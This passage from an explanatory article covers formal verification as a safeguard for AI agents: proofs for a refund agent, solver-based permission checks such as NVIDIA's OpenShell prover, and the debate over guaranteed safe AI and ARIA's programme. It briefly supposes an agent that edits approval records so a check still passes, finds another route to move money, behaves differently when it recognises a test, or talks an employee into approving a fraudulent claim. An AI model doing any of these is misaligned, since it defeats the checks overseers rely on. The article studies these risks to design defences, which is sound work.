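| New approval procedure | Nothing in the proof. Measure again how often employees approve undeserved refunds. |

Switching to a new language model can weaken the certificate even though the model doesn't appear in the proof. If the evidence for assumption 2 is that an older model tried and failed to move money by another route, a more capable model may succeed.

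If a tool lets the agent alter approval records, the agent can set ok to true itself. G(refund → ok) then still holds, but it no longer shows that anyone approved the refund.

A program can check changes in permissions automatically. Let limit(x) mean that the company's limits allow action x, and new(x) that the proposed permissions allow it. A solver then looks for an action x that satisfies

new(x) ∧ ¬limit(x)

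The solver searches for an action that the new permissions allow but the limits forbid. If there is none, the new permissions stay within the limits. If there is one, the solver returns it as a counterexample. Suppose the limits allow the agent to read only order records. A developer wants to give it access to one more kind of order but accidentally writes a rule that covers the whole database. The solver might return "read Alice's bank details", which a reviewer can understand without studying the rule.

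NVIDIA offers a check of this kind in OpenShell, its software for running agents in sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. OpenShell's policy prover either establishes that an agent's permissions stay within the operator's limits or returns a specific action that exceeds them. It accounts for access through outside services if the permissions model includes that access. OpenShell also keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox and supplies them only after checking that the request is authorized. A company could use the same arrangement to support assumption 2.

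Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a similar verifier for CEL, a small language for writing conditions such as access rules. In one example, an engineer assumes that every request to a server uses a port numbered either 80 or lower, or above 1024. The verifier searches all integers and reports port 81 as a counterexample.

These checks don't show that the limits are safe. If the limits allow the agent to read bank details and to send emails, adding a permission to send emails passes the check, even though an agent that can already read bank details could then leak them. Ruling this out requires a temporal property, such as "after reading one customer's bank details, the agent never writes to another customer". Removing a permission always passes the check and can't break a safety property of the agent's own actions, but it can stop the agent from working.

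### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for AI systems that act on the physical world and on society, a far broader scope than a payment tool's. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the model.

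Their case starts from the weakness of tests. Testers can't try every input, an adversary may be better at finding dangerous ones, and an AI system might recognize a test and behave differently in it. A guarantee could cover all inputs. Verification doesn't require understanding the AI system, because the verifier can check each proposed action before it takes effect, as the payment tool does. The world model doesn't have to predict people's behaviour either, because it can treat that behaviour as nondeterministic. The guarantee can also be probabilistic. When a critic thought that the approach promised a failure rate of zero, Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may itself set a limit on the probability of harm.

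The critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally verified the design of a computer that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification gave them confidence that the design was free of certain errors, but it guaranteed nothing about the landing. Dickson expects it will be a long time before anyone can build adequate models for the threats that worry people most. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, while predicting the effects of a new virus might require simulating a human body over years.

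Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, reaches a similar conclusion in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it among the methods used for safety, but he considers the weights of even a small language model far too complex to verify. He thinks that using a world model only replaces this problem with the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

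The point about weights barely weakens the proposal, because a verifier that checks actions never has to examine the weights. The doubt about world models is more serious. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The second argument seems weak to the extent that attack and defence need different models. An attacker needs a model that is accurate along one path to success, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every path. People may also be unable to read a model inside an AI system.

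Ammann gives a more detailed answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, using the same principle that made it safe to leave details out of the refund agent's model. It can be enough for a world model to state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, for instance. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This wouldn't require simulating a body. Ammann accepts that the check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The check would also cover only one kind of harm, since a DNA sequence can be dangerous without being able to enter cells by itself.

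Ammann also suggests monitoring whether the world behaves as the model predicts, switching to a cautious backup controller when it doesn't, and proving safety for only a short period at a time. Short periods make each proof easier, but the risks still add up over thousands of periods unless the monitor detects a wrong assumption before it causes harm.

Ammann says the approach is better suited to electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, than to chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. A commenter on the article, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but general AI systems to argue that they are necessary. The commenter also dismisses the idea that anyone can build models of this kind that are both sound and useful. Another reader asks how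 one would build such a model of human psychology.

Both sides accept that a proof is only as good as its model and that formal methods are useful in software. They disagree about whether a model of the physical and social world can include everything that might happen and still exclude enough to prove anything worthwhile. For the refund agent, the answer depends largely on the property. The proof of G(refund → ok) works even if the model lets employees approve or refuse whatever they like. But the same model can't be used to prove that the agent never talks an employee into approving a fraudulent claim, because it allows the employee to believe anything the agent writes. Excluding that possibility would require a theory of what persuades people.

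The argument about DNA synthesis machines has the same structure. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had written of AI systems that would produce only biochemical designs "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's article, Omohundro replied that nobody had proposed having a machine work out which sequences are safe. A board of experts would draw up a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. That is much more realistic, but the list now serves as ok. The proof guarantees that the machine follows the list, but the board can still list an unsafe sequence by mistake.

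Work since then has moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then programme director, explained that general AI systems had improved faster than expected, so it made more sense to build better verification tools for them than to train specialized systems. Ammann, now programme director, says that ARIA moved £18 million to the tools and that early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), formerly "Progress in GSAI", changed its name partly because "guarantee" doesn't suggest one imperfect layer of protection among several.

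None of this settles the dispute in the sceptics' favour, because ARIA gave other reasons for the change and still plans to apply the tools to physical systems. Cybersecurity is also the area where the sceptics had the fewest doubts. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show how quickly AI has improved at proving, but they don't settle the dispute against the sceptics either, because Dickson had expected that improvement and his main objections concerned models and specifications. A controller for an electricity grid, for example, would be better evidence if it came with a guarantee that outsiders could check and that held up over years of operation. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027.
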